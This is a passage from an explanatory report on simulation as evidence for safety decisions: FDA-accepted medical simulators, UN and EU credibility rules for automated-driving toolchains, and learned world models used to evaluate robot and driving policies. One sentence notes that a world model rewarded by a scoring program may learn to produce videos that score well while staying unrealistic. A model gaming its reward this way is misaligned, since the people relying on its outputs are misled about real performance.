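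The evidence for the correction supported its direction but gave little indication of its size. The researchers used data from 32 patients whose blood sugar had been lowered to 50 mg/dl in a controlled experiment. They fitted a simplified model to the data above 60 mg/dl and used it to predict the rest. As they had expected, the predictions were too low, because the model left out the hormones that push blood sugar back up. Those missing hormones could account for a small gap or a large one. Visentin and colleagues checked the simulator more directly by comparing it with glucose records from a clinical trial, and they report that it matched them.

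Dalla Man and colleagues disclosed two other limits. When the group built the first version, it had reliable data on how the model's parameters vary together only for adults without diabetes. It kept that pattern of variation and changed the averages, for example by making children more sensitive to insulin and adolescents less so. The second limit was that the FDA had accepted both the 2008 and 2013 versions for single meals only. A user could simulate several meals, but the results would not be realistic because a virtual patient's response to insulin never changed during the day. Kovatchev and colleagues had nevertheless illustrated the simulator with three days of three meals each. A later version made the response to insulin vary during the day and extended the simulator to several meals.

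The group learned about the excess of low blood sugar because the simulator had not replaced supervised trials in patients.

### Fewer patients in a trial of heart leads

A lead is an insulated wire that carries electrical signals between an implanted device and the heart. Every heartbeat bends it, and years of bending can break it. Aldieri and Curreli report that in 2018 the FDA accepted a clinical trial with added virtual patients as evidence that a type of lead for the left side of the heart had a low risk of fatigue fracture.

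A trial can recruit fewer real patients under the scheme described earlier, in which virtual patients count for more when they agree with real ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 150 real patients have no fractures. Statisticians can then be 95% confident that the true fracture rate is below about 2%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 patients without a fracture. If the simulation agrees with the real patients well enough for 150 virtual patients to count fully, the company can reach the 1% limit without recruiting anyone else.

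The comparator here is the real patients, who have the same lead in the same part of the body during the same trial, so applicability is less of a problem than with a bench test. But when fractures are rare, a good model and a mediocre one may both predict none in the first year, and the results of a short trial would match both predictions. The simulation therefore also needs evidence about what happens to the metal after many more heartbeats, which engineers can get by bending leads on a bench until they break.

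### Drug interactions

Liver enzymes break down many drugs. If a second drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down the first, the first can build up to a dangerous level. Companies usually study this by giving both drugs to volunteers, but they cannot test every combination that patients might take.

A *physiologically based pharmacokinetic* model represents the organs, the blood flow between them and the enzymes that break a drug down. Regulators have accepted predictions from such models in place of some drug interaction studies. For example, the developer of the cancer drug ibrutinib ran human studies with one drug that strongly blocks the enzyme that breaks ibrutinib down and another that strongly increases its activity. It then used simulation to predict the effect of moderate blockers, and those predictions went into the prescribing information.

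As with the fixed-dose example in the ICH guideline, the model filled a gap between observations in people. Researchers knew what happened with no blocker and with a strong one, and the moderate blockers lay in between. The question was also about the amount of drug in the blood, which is much easier to measure and predict than whether a patient will recover. The developer still had to run the two interaction studies and the clinical trials of the drug itself.

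### Repeating trials in simulation

VICTRE, the FDA's Virtual Imaging Clinical Trial for Regulatory Evaluation, compared ordinary digital mammography with tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from several angles into a layered picture of the breast. FDA scientists generated virtual breasts, placed lesions in some of them and simulated the X-ray images. A program then searched the images for the lesions. The scientists compared the results with those of a human trial that a manufacturer had already run, and both trials favored tomosynthesis.

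VICTRE therefore showed that a simulation could reach the same conclusion as one human trial, at least for the overall comparison. It did not remove the need for that trial, which the manufacturer had already completed. The flow-diverter study described earlier also reproduced completed trials. Doctors would still have to check in real patients that the aneurysms sealed.

Reproducing a known result is weaker evidence than predicting an unknown one. Researchers who know the answer can stop adjusting their model once it matches, even without intending to cheat. They can reduce this problem by publishing the model and its predictions before the human trial's results come out.

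Researchers may have to validate a model in new patients even after it has performed well against laboratory and patient data. Aldieri and Curreli describe a model that uses a CT scan to estimate the risk that a person's hip would break in a fall. The proposal was to use it instead of the usual bone density measurement to help choose the dose of an osteoporosis drug. In laboratory tests, it predicted strain to within about 7% and breaking load to within about 16%. It also distinguished patients with fractures from those without better than bone density did, scoring 85% against 75% on a measure where guessing would score 50%. Aldieri and Curreli still concluded that it needed clinical validation designed like a trial, with new patients, random assignment and blinding.

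### A simulated patient for ventilators

A mechanical ventilator supports people who cannot breathe adequately on their own. As a patient recovers, hospital staff gradually reduce the support, a process called weaning. Some ventilators can wean patients automatically. SmartCare/PS, made by the German company Dräger, monitors the patient's breathing and adjusts how much pressure the ventilator uses to assist each breath. It has been in use for more than two decades.

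Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, assessed whether a simulated patient is good enough for testing algorithms of this kind. They intend the simulated patient as an alternative to animal tests. A later in silico trial, which they have not run, would test whether the algorithm keeps breathing within set limits, avoids pressures that could injure the lungs and stays in time with the patient's own breaths.

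The researchers followed the FDA's nine steps and set their acceptance criteria in advance. A prediction passed if it lay within a 90% confidence interval or its average error was at most 10%. Where neither measure applied, their criteria also let them accept a result with a "well-reasoned justification".

| What they tested | Comparator | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen and carbon dioxide in the lungs as breathing increases | Published data | Within the 90% interval |
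| Effect of blood passing through the lungs without picking up oxygen | Published data | Within the 90% interval |
| Change in breathing when blood gases change | Published data | Within the 90% interval, error under 10% |
| Response to different levels of ventilator support | Published data | Error under 10% |
| Breaths out of time with the ventilator | Published data | Difference under 5% |
| Lung volume over time | Four patients | *R*² from 0.81 to 0.98 |
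| Exhaled carbon dioxide over time | Four patients | *R*² from 0.92 to 0.98 |

*R*² measures how closely the predicted curve follows the real one, and 1 is a perfect match. For these tests, the researchers tuned the model to the first part of a patient's record, fixed the parameters and predicted a later part of the same record.

The model's typical error in lung volume was largest for the patient whose pressure setting changed during the later period, at 118 milliliters, compared with 21 to 81 for the other three. One patient cannot establish a pattern, but a weaning algorithm changes settings all the time, so more data are needed on patients whose settings change. The model also used the airway pressures recorded during treatment as input, so the test does not show what would have happened if another algorithm had chosen different pressures.

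In the sensitivity analysis, the volume of each breath stayed fairly stable as the model's parameters varied, but breathing rate and exhaled carbon dioxide changed substantially. The weaning algorithm uses all three signals, so an error in breathing rate or carbon dioxide could make it reduce support too early or too late.

Hennigs and colleagues scored the strength of their evidence from 1 (weak) to 4 (very good). The overall average was 2.15, slightly above "moderate". The plausibility of the model, which they judged from published literature and expert opinion, had the highest average, 3.29, and the test on four patients had the lowest, 1.58.

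They considered this sufficient because they had rated model risk as medium-low, but that rating is questionable. They rated the model's influence as medium because bench tests, studies in living subjects and clinical data would also inform the decision, and the consequence of an error as low partly because later tests would catch it. The same later tests therefore lowered both parts of the risk rating. A low rating is hard to justify if the consequence means the harm to a patient whose ventilator withdraws support too early.

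The researchers also hadn't finished checking the software. They had done basic checks, but not a full code review or a complete study of whether smaller time steps changed the results. They acknowledge that their validation results depend on the code being correct, and that they must complete this work before anyone uses the model in a regulatory submission. Their conclusion that the model is fit for purpose is therefore provisional.

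SmartCare/PS was a sensible first choice because its long clinical record gives researchers something to compare a simulated trial with. However, the team built its version of the algorithm from public descriptions, so it may differ from Dräger's code. A developer testing its own product could use the actual code, but a new product would have no clinical record to check the simulation against.

### What the accepted cases have in common

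Among the six cases, simulation replaced animal tests once, and the ventilator researchers hope to do the same. It also reduced the size of one human trial and replaced some small human studies of drug interactions. Simulation did not replace a bench test in any of the six, but Viceconti and colleagues report that it already replaces some, and FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* notes that device makers have submitted simulations as supporting evidence for many years. Bench-test replacements are probably missing from the six cases because a routine stress calculation in a company's application attracts much less attention than a virtual clinical trial.

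Failures are harder to find because a company has little reason to announce that a regulator rejected its model, so published cases give a flattering picture. According to the FDA, many existing models have never been rigorously evaluated. *A risk and credibility framework for in silico clinical trials* (2023) includes a high-risk example in which the planned clinical validation would have fallen short of its targets. The developers of such a model could learn this before paying for the study, but the example also shows that a reasonable-looking plan may be too weak.

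In each of the three cases where simulation affected a regulatory decision, the question was narrow and researchers could compare the model with human data close to the intended use. The diabetes group had glucose records, the lead trial had real patients with the lead, and the ibrutinib model had two human interaction studies. Researchers also understood the relevant physics or physiology fairly well. This understanding did not prevent the low-blood-sugar error, but it let researchers trace the error to a particular equation and correct it.

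It also mattered that the simulator was replacing animal tests. Dogs are imperfect stand-ins for people with diabetes, and a small animal study cannot cover the range of human responses. Since the dog tests didn't predict human results perfectly, the simulator didn't have to either to be a reasonable substitute. A supervised trial in people is much harder to replace because it measures the outcome that the simulation is meant to predict.

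The main difficulty in using the diabetes simulator as a precedent for AI is that it only allowed developers to go from a simulated test to a small, supervised human trial. A developer who wants to release an AI agent to the public based on simulated tests alone is asking for more than the diabetes group requested or received.

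## How does the law on automated driving treat simulated tests?

Legal rules on simulated evidence already apply to *automated driving systems*, the hardware and software that together do all the driving under stated conditions, from braking to deciding when to overtake. The European Union has had such rules since 2022, and a United Nations forum adopted two more sets in June 2026. These AI-based systems rely on learned components to recognise what is on the road, and in some designs a single learned model turns camera images directly into steering and braking.

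Road testing alone can't show that an automated driving system is safe enough. The EU rules give one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) as an example of a safety target. By the same arithmetic as in the heart-lead trial, a manufacturer would need about 30 million hours without a death to be 95% confident of meeting it. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would take more than eight years to drive that many hours. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) add in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that a software change can require new evidence, and that road tests expose other people to the failures engineers are trying to find.

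### The UN rules of June 2026

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), adopted two texts because countries have joined two different agreements. The UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. The drafters aimed for the same technical requirements in both texts.

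Neither text binds manufacturers everywhere yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that entry into force was expected in about a month, which was too optimistic for the UN Regulation. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. It therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

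The GTR passed on 24 June. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan and the United States, voted for it, and three abstained. It still has to enter national law. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, each signatory should start the process of adopting all or part of a GTR, but can decline if it gives its reasons in writing.

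UNECE's *ADS* (2026) summarises the main duties under the proposed GTR. A manufacturer must have a *safety management system*, meaning company-wide procedures for controlling risk throughout the vehicle's life, and submit it to an audit. It must also test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It then combines the results in a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The standard is the performance of a competent human driver.

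Once the vehicle is on the road, the manufacturer must monitor its performance and report on it, and the vehicle must store safety-relevant data. An amendment of June 2026 requires vehicles to store images from seven seconds before to seven seconds after a recorded event. These records could help engineers rebuild a crash in the simulator and check whether the simulated car crashes too.

Manufacturers also have to show that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet credibility criteria. According to UNECE's summary, the same amendment added a requirement that manufacturers document the scope of each simulation *toolchain* and identify its limitations. A toolchain is the set of connected programs that model the road, traffic, sensors and vehicle. The amendment dates from 10 June, two weeks before the vote, and UNECE's session report lists it among the documents that make up the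 adopted GTR.

Suppose a toolchain models cameras in daylight and light rain but cannot reproduce the glare of a low sun. The manufacturer would have to document this limitation, and an authority would then have good reason to reject simulated sunset drives as evidence. The limitation also matters when the authority runs its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims, because under guidance proposed at UNECE, these tests may be virtual but should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability.

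The rules are closer to the FDA's approach than to a fixed pass/fail test. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records Japan's representative saying in March that the drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A separate document will explain how to meet the requirements without adding any obligations, and its draft includes frameworks for judging the credibility of simulations. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

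### The EU's credibility assessment

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) governs type-approval, in which a public authority approves a vehicle design. As first adopted, it covered fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area or along a predefined route, or that park themselves in predefined facilities. The regulation has changed since, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026.

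The Commission wanted authorities to have criteria for judging a manufacturer's validation results, particularly those from virtual toolchains. Its research centre published voluntary guidance on applying the regulation, *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024), which divides the credibility assessment into five parts. A hypothetical small automated shuttle bus can illustrate them.

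1. **Management of modelling and simulation.** This part concerns how the manufacturer runs its simulation work. For the shuttle, an authority might ask who built the braking model, what experience they had, and which version of the model produced a particular result.
2. **Analysis and description.** The manufacturer describes the toolchain and its use. The shuttle's toolchain might contain a map of the route, simulated pedestrians, a camera model and a model of the brakes.
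3. **Verification.** Engineers could halve the simulation's time step, for example, and see whether the shuttle still stops in the same place.
4. **Validation.** Engineers could have the real shuttle brake for a dummy on a track and repeat the same run in simulation.
5. **Credibility assessment.** The last part is the overall judgment on whether the toolchain is good enough for its purpose.

The manufacturer also sets the safety target. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that the figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour is only an example, and that a manufacturer may use any qualitative or quantitative measure it can justify. The manufacturer must take account of available accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the technology. The risk must be no higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service, but the manufacturer identifies which service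 is comparable. For example, a shuttle might look safe compared with city buses but less safe compared with slow buses on a private campus.

The UN has applied the same idea to driver-assistance systems, in which a human remains responsible for the vehicle throughout. Its regulation on these systems has an annex of principles for assessing the credibility of virtual toolchains.

### Comparison with the medical procedure

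| Medical procedure | Law on automated driving |
|---|---|
| Question of interest: one narrow question about the product | Whether the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, which manufacturers examine scenario by scenario |
| Context of use: the simulation's role, its conditions and the other evidence | The operational design domain, with the toolchain's scope and limitations |
| Model influence: the weight of the simulation beside other evidence | Depends on how much track and road testing accompanies the simulation |
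| Decision consequence: harm to the patient | Harm to passengers and to other road users |
| Verification and validation of the model | Verification and validation of the toolchain |
| The company proposes how good is good enough | The manufacturer sets and justifies its acceptance criteria |
| FDA reviewers can reject the argument | Under type-approval, an authority or its technical service assesses the evidence |
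| The nine steps end with a credibility report | Monitoring and reporting continue once the vehicle is in use |

The biggest difference at the start is that driving law requires an answer to a question close to "Is the device safe?", which the FDA considers too broad. Scenarios divide that question into narrower ones. The EU regulation distinguishes nominal scenarios (ordinary traffic), critical scenarios (such as heavy rain or a low sun that blinds the cameras) and failure scenarios (in which part of the vehicle or driving system breaks). "Does the shuttle stop for a child who steps out from behind a parked van?" is about as narrow as the FDA's question on implant fracture. A manufacturer has to answer many such questions, and one missing scenario can undermine the overall conclusion.

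The *operational design domain* serves much of the same purpose as a context of use. It is the conditions in which the manufacturer designed the system to drive, and it may include limits on place, weather, time of day, traffic and type of road. For the shuttle, it might be one four-kilometre route, in daylight, without snow, at no more than 30 kilometres per hour. The simulator then doesn't have to reproduce motorway speeds or ice. Engineers can also drive that route to collect real data, so the conditions of validation are closer to the conditions of use.

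A vehicle can also help enforce its own limits, for example by stopping safely when snow begins to fall, whereas a pill cannot stop working when a doctor prescribes it to a kind of patient the company never studied. A simulation of the shuttle has to cover the edge of the domain as well as the inside, because a shuttle that fails to detect the snow will keep driving in conditions that nobody validated.

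The domain does not specify the role of the simulation, which is part of a context of use. Two manufacturers with identical shuttles and routes could use the same toolchain, one to plan track tests and the other to replace them, and replacing them calls for stronger validation. The safety case is the natural place for a manufacturer to state and defend this choice.

The domain also limits roads and weather much more than it limits how people behave. On a short route in good light, a cyclist can still swerve and a pedestrian can still turn back halfway across. The GTR's scenario annex lists the behaviours of animals in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. A simulator has to reproduce how these road users react to the vehicle, a kind of behaviour that medical simulations mostly leave out.

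### How well driving simulators match the road

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, selected from 4,195 publications, that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulated and real driving tests. Simulated tests that are easier to pass than real ones create what they call "false confidence", which leads to false clearances.

In earlier experiments, failures found in simulation did not always recur on the matching physical vehicle. Different simulators gave different results for the same driver-assistance system, and their results differed from reality. Some gave different results when researchers repeated the same test.

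The form of the test can also affect which inputs cause failures. Researchers can play recorded images to the driving software and check its responses, or they can let the software drive. A recording continues in the same way whatever the software does, but when the software drives, each turn of the wheel changes what the camera sees next, so a small mistake can grow or correct itself.

The review divides a test into six components, each of which can be real or simulated. The errors in the table are invented examples.

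| Component | An error that could cause a false clearance |
|---|---|
| Scenario (road and weather) | The simulated road has more grip than the real one |
| Actors (other road users) | Simulated pedestrians never change their minds |
| Perception | The camera images contain no glare |
| Localization | The car always knows exactly where it is |
| Actuation | The brakes respond instantly |
| Control computer and driving software | The software runs faster than it would in the car |

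This breakdown is useful because labels such as "simulated" and "physical" leave out a lot about a test. In *vehicle-in-the-loop* testing, a real car might drive on an empty track while its software reacts to virtual traffic. Because the brakes are real and the pedestrians are virtual, the test provides much better evidence about stopping distance than about how people behave. Small model cars have physical sensors and motors, but this does not establish that the results apply to a full-size car.

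About 76% of the studies try to reduce the gap, mostly by making scenarios, road users and sensor data more realistic. Of them, 94% report some kind of validation or measurement. However, only 61 of the 235, about a quarter, report more than one of four types of measure: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. A study can therefore show that its simulated images look more like real ones without showing that the simulated car brakes at the same moment as a real one would.

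Even the 61 studies do not establish that a particular discrepancy changes the verdict. The software may be unaffected by simulated road markings that look wrong to a person, yet strongly affected by a change too slight for a person to notice. To find the rate of false clearances, an authority needs engineers to run the same scenarios in simulation and on a track and record a pass or fail for each run. Measures of realism can help explain why two verdicts differ, but they cannot replace this direct comparison.

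These problems arise even in classical simulators, where engineers specify and build the scenes instead of having the simulator learn them from driving data.

### Self-reported claims and assembled models

In *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough*, Barbedienne, Lanugue and colleagues (2026) compare five approaches to assessing credibility, including NASA's standard and the EU regulation. The team comes from a French research institute and companies that include Renault and Stellantis. They found two weaknesses shared by the approaches. Credibility claims rely largely on self-reported information that outsiders have few ways to check, and the methods suit single models, whereas engineers usually combine several. They also consider the EU regulation useful but "general and qualitative".

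Self-reporting is a particular problem when a car maker buys models from suppliers. A common file format lets a supplier deliver a model that the car maker can run without seeing its equations, so the car maker may have to rely on the supplier's claims about its accuracy.

Assembly is a problem because small errors add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simulated car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour stops two metres short of a pedestrian. Each model in the toolchain is slightly optimistic:

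| Model | Error | Extra distance in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Detects the pedestrian 0.1 seconds too early | 1.4 m |
| Control computer | Reacts 0.05 seconds too fast | 0.7 m |
| Brakes | Slow the car at 8 m/s² instead of 7.5 | 0.8 m |
| Total | | 2.9 m |

No single error would use up the two-metre margin, so three teams could each report that their model is good enough. But with the errors combined, the real car hits the pedestrian at about 13 kilometres per hour. Errors can also cancel out, so correcting one of them may make the whole simulation less accurate.

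Barbedienne and colleagues examine ways to find which models most affect the final result. In the Morris method, engineers start from a random set of inputs, change them one at a time and record how much the output changes, then repeat this from other starting points. With 50 inputs and 10 starting points, this takes 10 × (50 + 1) = 510 runs, which is practical for many simulators. However, the method ranks individual inputs rather than whole models, and it needs a single number as its output, such as the shortest distance between car and pedestrian. It also measures how strongly an error would affect the result but doesn't find the error.

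Braun, Steimle and colleagues (2024), in *A Concept for Semi-Automatic Configuration of Sufficiently Valid Simulation Setups*, propose a stricter way to assemble models. Each model comes with a "contract" that states an assumption, *A*, about the conditions of use and a guarantee, *G*, about its validity under those conditions. A tyre model might assume a dry road and a speed below 60 kilometres per hour, and guarantee the braking distance to within 5%. The test has a contract of its own. The combined models qualify only if their assumption covers every condition that the test allows and their guarantee is at least as strict as the one that the test requires:

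*A*(test) ⊆ *A*(models) and *G*(models) ⊆ *G*(test)

The method also produces monitors that run alongside the simulation. A monitor could raise an alarm if the car reached 70 kilometres per hour, a speed at which nobody had validated the tyre model. Such a monitor would also help with the aggressive insulin controllers described earlier. Somebody still has to establish that each guarantee is true, and Braun and colleagues acknowledge that contracts become burdensome when there are many conditions to track.

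The new UN rules partly address the complaint about self-reporting. Manufacturers face an audit of their safety management, authorities can run confirmatory tests, and performance data keep coming in after the vehicle is on the road. SAE's *ADS* (2026), an April proposal from an engineering standards body, would let assessors point out situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and request more tests. But the manufacturer still chooses the toolchain, validates it and describes its limitations, and the manufacturer can describe only the limitations it knows about. For example, the builders of the diabetes simulator would not have listed its low-blood-sugar error in 2008.

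A confirmatory track test is the best check because its result doesn't depend on the manufacturer's simulator. The June amendment refers to cases in which confirmatory track testing is "conducted or required", which suggests that some approvals will be granted without it.

EU guidance calls for verification and validation of the toolchain, which is the assembly, as well as a description of it, so the criticism about assemblies is a little unfair to the EU. The UN duty to document scope and limitations also applies to the toolchain. Both requirements apply at the right level, but neither explains how errors in the parts combine. Engineers can avoid the question by comparing complete simulated drives with complete drives on a track, where any combined error will show up in the stopping distance, but only for situations they can stage safely. For the rest, including many of the dangerous ones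 that made simulation attractive, they have to infer the accuracy of the whole toolchain from tests of its parts and from milder situations. Monitoring may expose a mistake in that inference, but only after a vehicle has met the situation on a public road.

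## Can a learned world model judge a robot or a car?

Engineers who build a classical simulator specify how the brakes, tyres and cameras behave. A learned world model picks up this behaviour from video paired with the actions a robot or car took at each moment. The best of these models rank robot policies in nearly the same order as real trials do. It is much less certain that they can show a particular policy is good enough to use. In tests, two driving models often failed to follow the commands they received.

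The main attraction of a learned world model is that it saves human work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 2,500 real-robot trials in one study took 100 hours of human work, because someone has to watch the robot and reset the objects after each attempt. A classical simulator avoids this, but engineers first have to model every object in the scene. A world model can start from a photograph instead.

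### How the test works

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup in a bowl. The test starts from an image of a real table and repeats three steps:

1. The policy receives the image and the instruction, and chooses an action, such as moving the gripper two centimetres to the left.
2. The world model receives the image and the action, and generates the image that the camera would show next.
3. The policy receives the generated image and chooses its next action.

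After perhaps 30 seconds of simulated time, a judge scores the resulting video. The policy is the real program, while the table, the cup and the arm's movements are generated. Because each generated image feeds into the next, a cup that looks slightly distorted after two seconds may have merged with the table after twenty.

Judging whether the robot succeeded is a further source of error. A classical simulator stores the cup's position as a set of numbers, so a simple rule can check whether the cup is in the bowl. A generated video contains only pixels, and usually another AI model has to interpret them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the best of 13 such judges reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the judge labels correctly. A judge that correctly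 labelled 90% of successes and 64% of failures would score 0.77, but it would label more than a third of the failures as successes.

The judge also has to determine whether the policy or the world model caused a failure. If the cup vanishes halfway through the video, the policy cannot put it in the bowl, but a judge that reports only success or failure will count this against the policy. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, to give 0 to 5 points for progress. This judge checks for glitches in the view from the robot's wrist, where they show up most, and measures progress in the views from two fixed cameras. The policy keeps the points it earned before the world model went wrong. This is a fair way to compare policies, but it is less suitable for safety testing because it cannot show whether a policy would have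 dropped the cup after the glitch.

### The simulator as the unproven part

Engineers usually test a policy in a simulator they already trust. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues, July 2026) argues that when the simulator is a learned world model, it needs testing before the policy does. Engineers can check a classical simulator's brake model against physics and its camera model against recorded images, but a world model has no separate brake model to check, and it generates futures that nobody has recorded.

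The contrast is slightly overstated. The review by Lambertenghi and colleagues found that results from classical driving simulators also differ from real driving and from one another. Although Oefinger and colleagues call a generative model's gap from reality "immeasurable", researchers can partly measure it by running the same policy on a real robot and comparing the results. But they cannot check every future that the model generates, and the unchecked ones may include a critical crash.

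A learned world model is less reliable for actions that are rare in its training data. A driving model learns from human drivers, who seldom steer toward oncoming traffic or brake hard on an empty motorway. It learns *p*(*o*′ | *o*, *a*), the probability of the next observation *o*′ given the current observation *o* and the action *a*, and can estimate this well only for combinations of *o* and *a* that occur often enough in the recordings. But the policy under test chooses its own actions, and a dangerous policy is likely to choose ones that careful drivers avoided. The model is therefore least reliable for the policies that it is most important to catch. A virtual patient has the same problem when an aggressive insulin controller pushes its blood sugar to levels at which nobody has validated the simulation.

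Robot recordings have a further bias, since most show successful demonstrations. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* that this limits a model's ability to predict failures. A model trained on thousands of recordings of cups rising after the gripper closed might show a cup rising even when the gripper missed it, which would be a false clearance.

One benchmark tests for this error by giving world models actions in which the robot never touches the object and checking whether they show an interaction anyway. *PrimeSim* (Davies, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that its own model scored 85.7 on this part of the benchmark, while five others scored between 57.8 and 77.5 (higher is better). All six did much worse at showing how objects respond to pushing, pulling, rotating, shaking and dropping, with PrimeSim scoring 37.1 and none of the others exceeding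 25.

One way to fill the gaps in the data is to alter successful demonstrations so that they fail. Tu and colleagues do this by, for example, shifting the robot's hand or changing when the gripper closes. They have no real videos of these failures, so they reward their model when its video matches the altered action and a scoring program rates it as physically plausible. The model may then learn to produce videos that score well even if they are unrealistic, so someone still has to compare the failures it generates with real ones.

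The other way is to collect more varied data. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues, 2026) used a script to generate 10,000 episodes of random interaction for one task, pushing a T-shaped block in a physics simulator. A real robot arm can also push blocks around a table at random without much risk. Car makers cannot have cars swerve at random on public roads, so the gaps in driving data will be harder to fill.

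### Five levels of admissibility

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, L0 to L4, for deciding when to rely on a world model's evaluations. A model must meet each level before it can reach the next.

| Level | What the developer must show | What a verdict is worth |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks realistic and stays stable | Nothing yet |
| L1: action-robust | Different actions lead to correspondingly different videos | The model responds to the policy, but perhaps wrongly |
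| L2: envelope-declared | The model's reactions match reality within declared conditions and for a declared length of time, and it refuses inputs outside them | Valid within those limits |
| L3: failure-attributable | A method can tell the simulator's failures from the policy's | Failures at and beyond the limits become visible, but verdicts there still don't count |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Simulated and real results correlate within the limits | Counts as safety evidence |

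L2 resembles the operational design domain of an automated vehicle, except that a manufacturer chooses that domain, for example by deciding that its shuttle will not drive in snow. The developer of a world model has to discover the model's limits from the training data and from tests, because nobody decides what the model has learned. The UN's new duty to document a toolchain's scope and limitations would be hard to meet without knowing those limits.

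Testers also need a way to detect when a policy has led the model into situations it can't predict reliably. One method is to train several versions of the model and compare their predictions. If one version predicts that the car will skid and another predicts that it will grip the road, the situation is probably unfamiliar. However, versions trained on the same recordings can make the same mistake, and comparing them won't reveal it.

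Oefinger and colleagues present the five levels as a first proposal and have not established that they are sufficient or in the right order. No general method exists yet for declaring and enforcing the limits in L2, and L3 requires records of real failures, which are scarce.

The levels also have no equivalent of model risk. Each level has the same requirements whether a developer uses the world model to choose which policy to try on a real robot or to skip real-robot tests altogether. Developers could fix this by rating the risk first, as in V&V 40, and then deciding which level the use requires.

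### Better pictures, worse driving

Oefinger and colleagues applied the lower levels to two driving models, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025. They instructed each model to continue 400 short clips of real driving with one of eight manoeuvres, such as curving left or stopping. A separate program then worked out the car's manoeuvre and path from the generated video.

| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
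| Difference from real video (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| The same, with more weight on motion (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Difference from real driving paths (lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Share of videos showing the commanded manoeuvre | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average distance from the commanded path | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Longest time tested with an average error within 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

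Vista did better on both measures of video quality, but Epona followed commands better. Both followed commands better than chance (0.125), so both reached L1, but Epona still showed the wrong manoeuvre in almost half of its videos. If a policy brakes and the generated car keeps going, the judge scores a drive that the policy did not choose.

The limit in the last row of the table is half the width of a typical American traffic lane. An emergency stop from 50 kilometres per hour takes about 1.9 seconds at a deceleration of 7.5 m/s², so on average Vista would drift past that limit before the car stopped.

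The two models differ in design, training data and size, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. The researchers generated Epona's videos themselves but scored Vista on videos that another group had released. On real clips, the program that reads the manoeuvres misplaced the path by 0.77 metres on average and misnamed about 6% of manoeuvres. The different video sources and the program's errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 0.33 against 0.54. Still, a single pair of models can only show that the better-looking one may follow commands worse, and gives little evidence of how often this happens.

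Neither model reached L2, because the researchers compared each path only with the command, not with the motion of a real car. A real car that turns too sharply on a wet road will slide, so a world model in which the car followed the command perfectly would be wrong and would make a reckless policy look safe.

Ma and colleagues found something similar for robots in a much larger study. They chained 324,000 segments of simulated video into complete attempts at a task, which people compared with real attempts. A model's value as a test depended more on how well it followed actions over a long run than on how realistic it looked over a short one. Raters gave 2 or 3 points when the model predicted the correct outcome, depending on video quality, and 0 or 1 when it didn't. The scale rightly puts the correct outcome ahead of video quality. But it scores a simulated success for a real failure the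 same way as a simulated failure for a real success, so a model's average score doesn't show its rate of false clearances.

### How well the results agree

RoboWorld has the most impressive comparison with real robots. Jeon and colleagues trained a world model on many recordings of one type of robot setup, then tested eight policies that other researchers had already run on real robots of that type. They took the opening images from the real trials and let each policy continue inside the world model, which gave 4,186 simulated attempts. They then compared the policies' simulated scores with the real-world leaderboard.

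The correlation was *r* = 0.989, where 1 would mean that the eight points lay exactly on a rising straight line and 0 would mean no linear relationship. The test took 100 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor. At the rate Ma and colleagues cite, the same number of real attempts would take about 167 hours of human work.

The correlation rose as the researchers averaged over more attempts, which suggests that individual attempts were much less reliable than the overall scores. The world model had learned from the same type of robot, so the study supports using it for new scenes and tasks with that robot but provides little evidence about other robots. In one example, a policy reached for the wrong object in both reality and simulation. This kind of failure may be fairly easy to reproduce because the mistake depends mainly on the opening image, while a cup that slips because the gripper is slightly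 wet would be a harder test.

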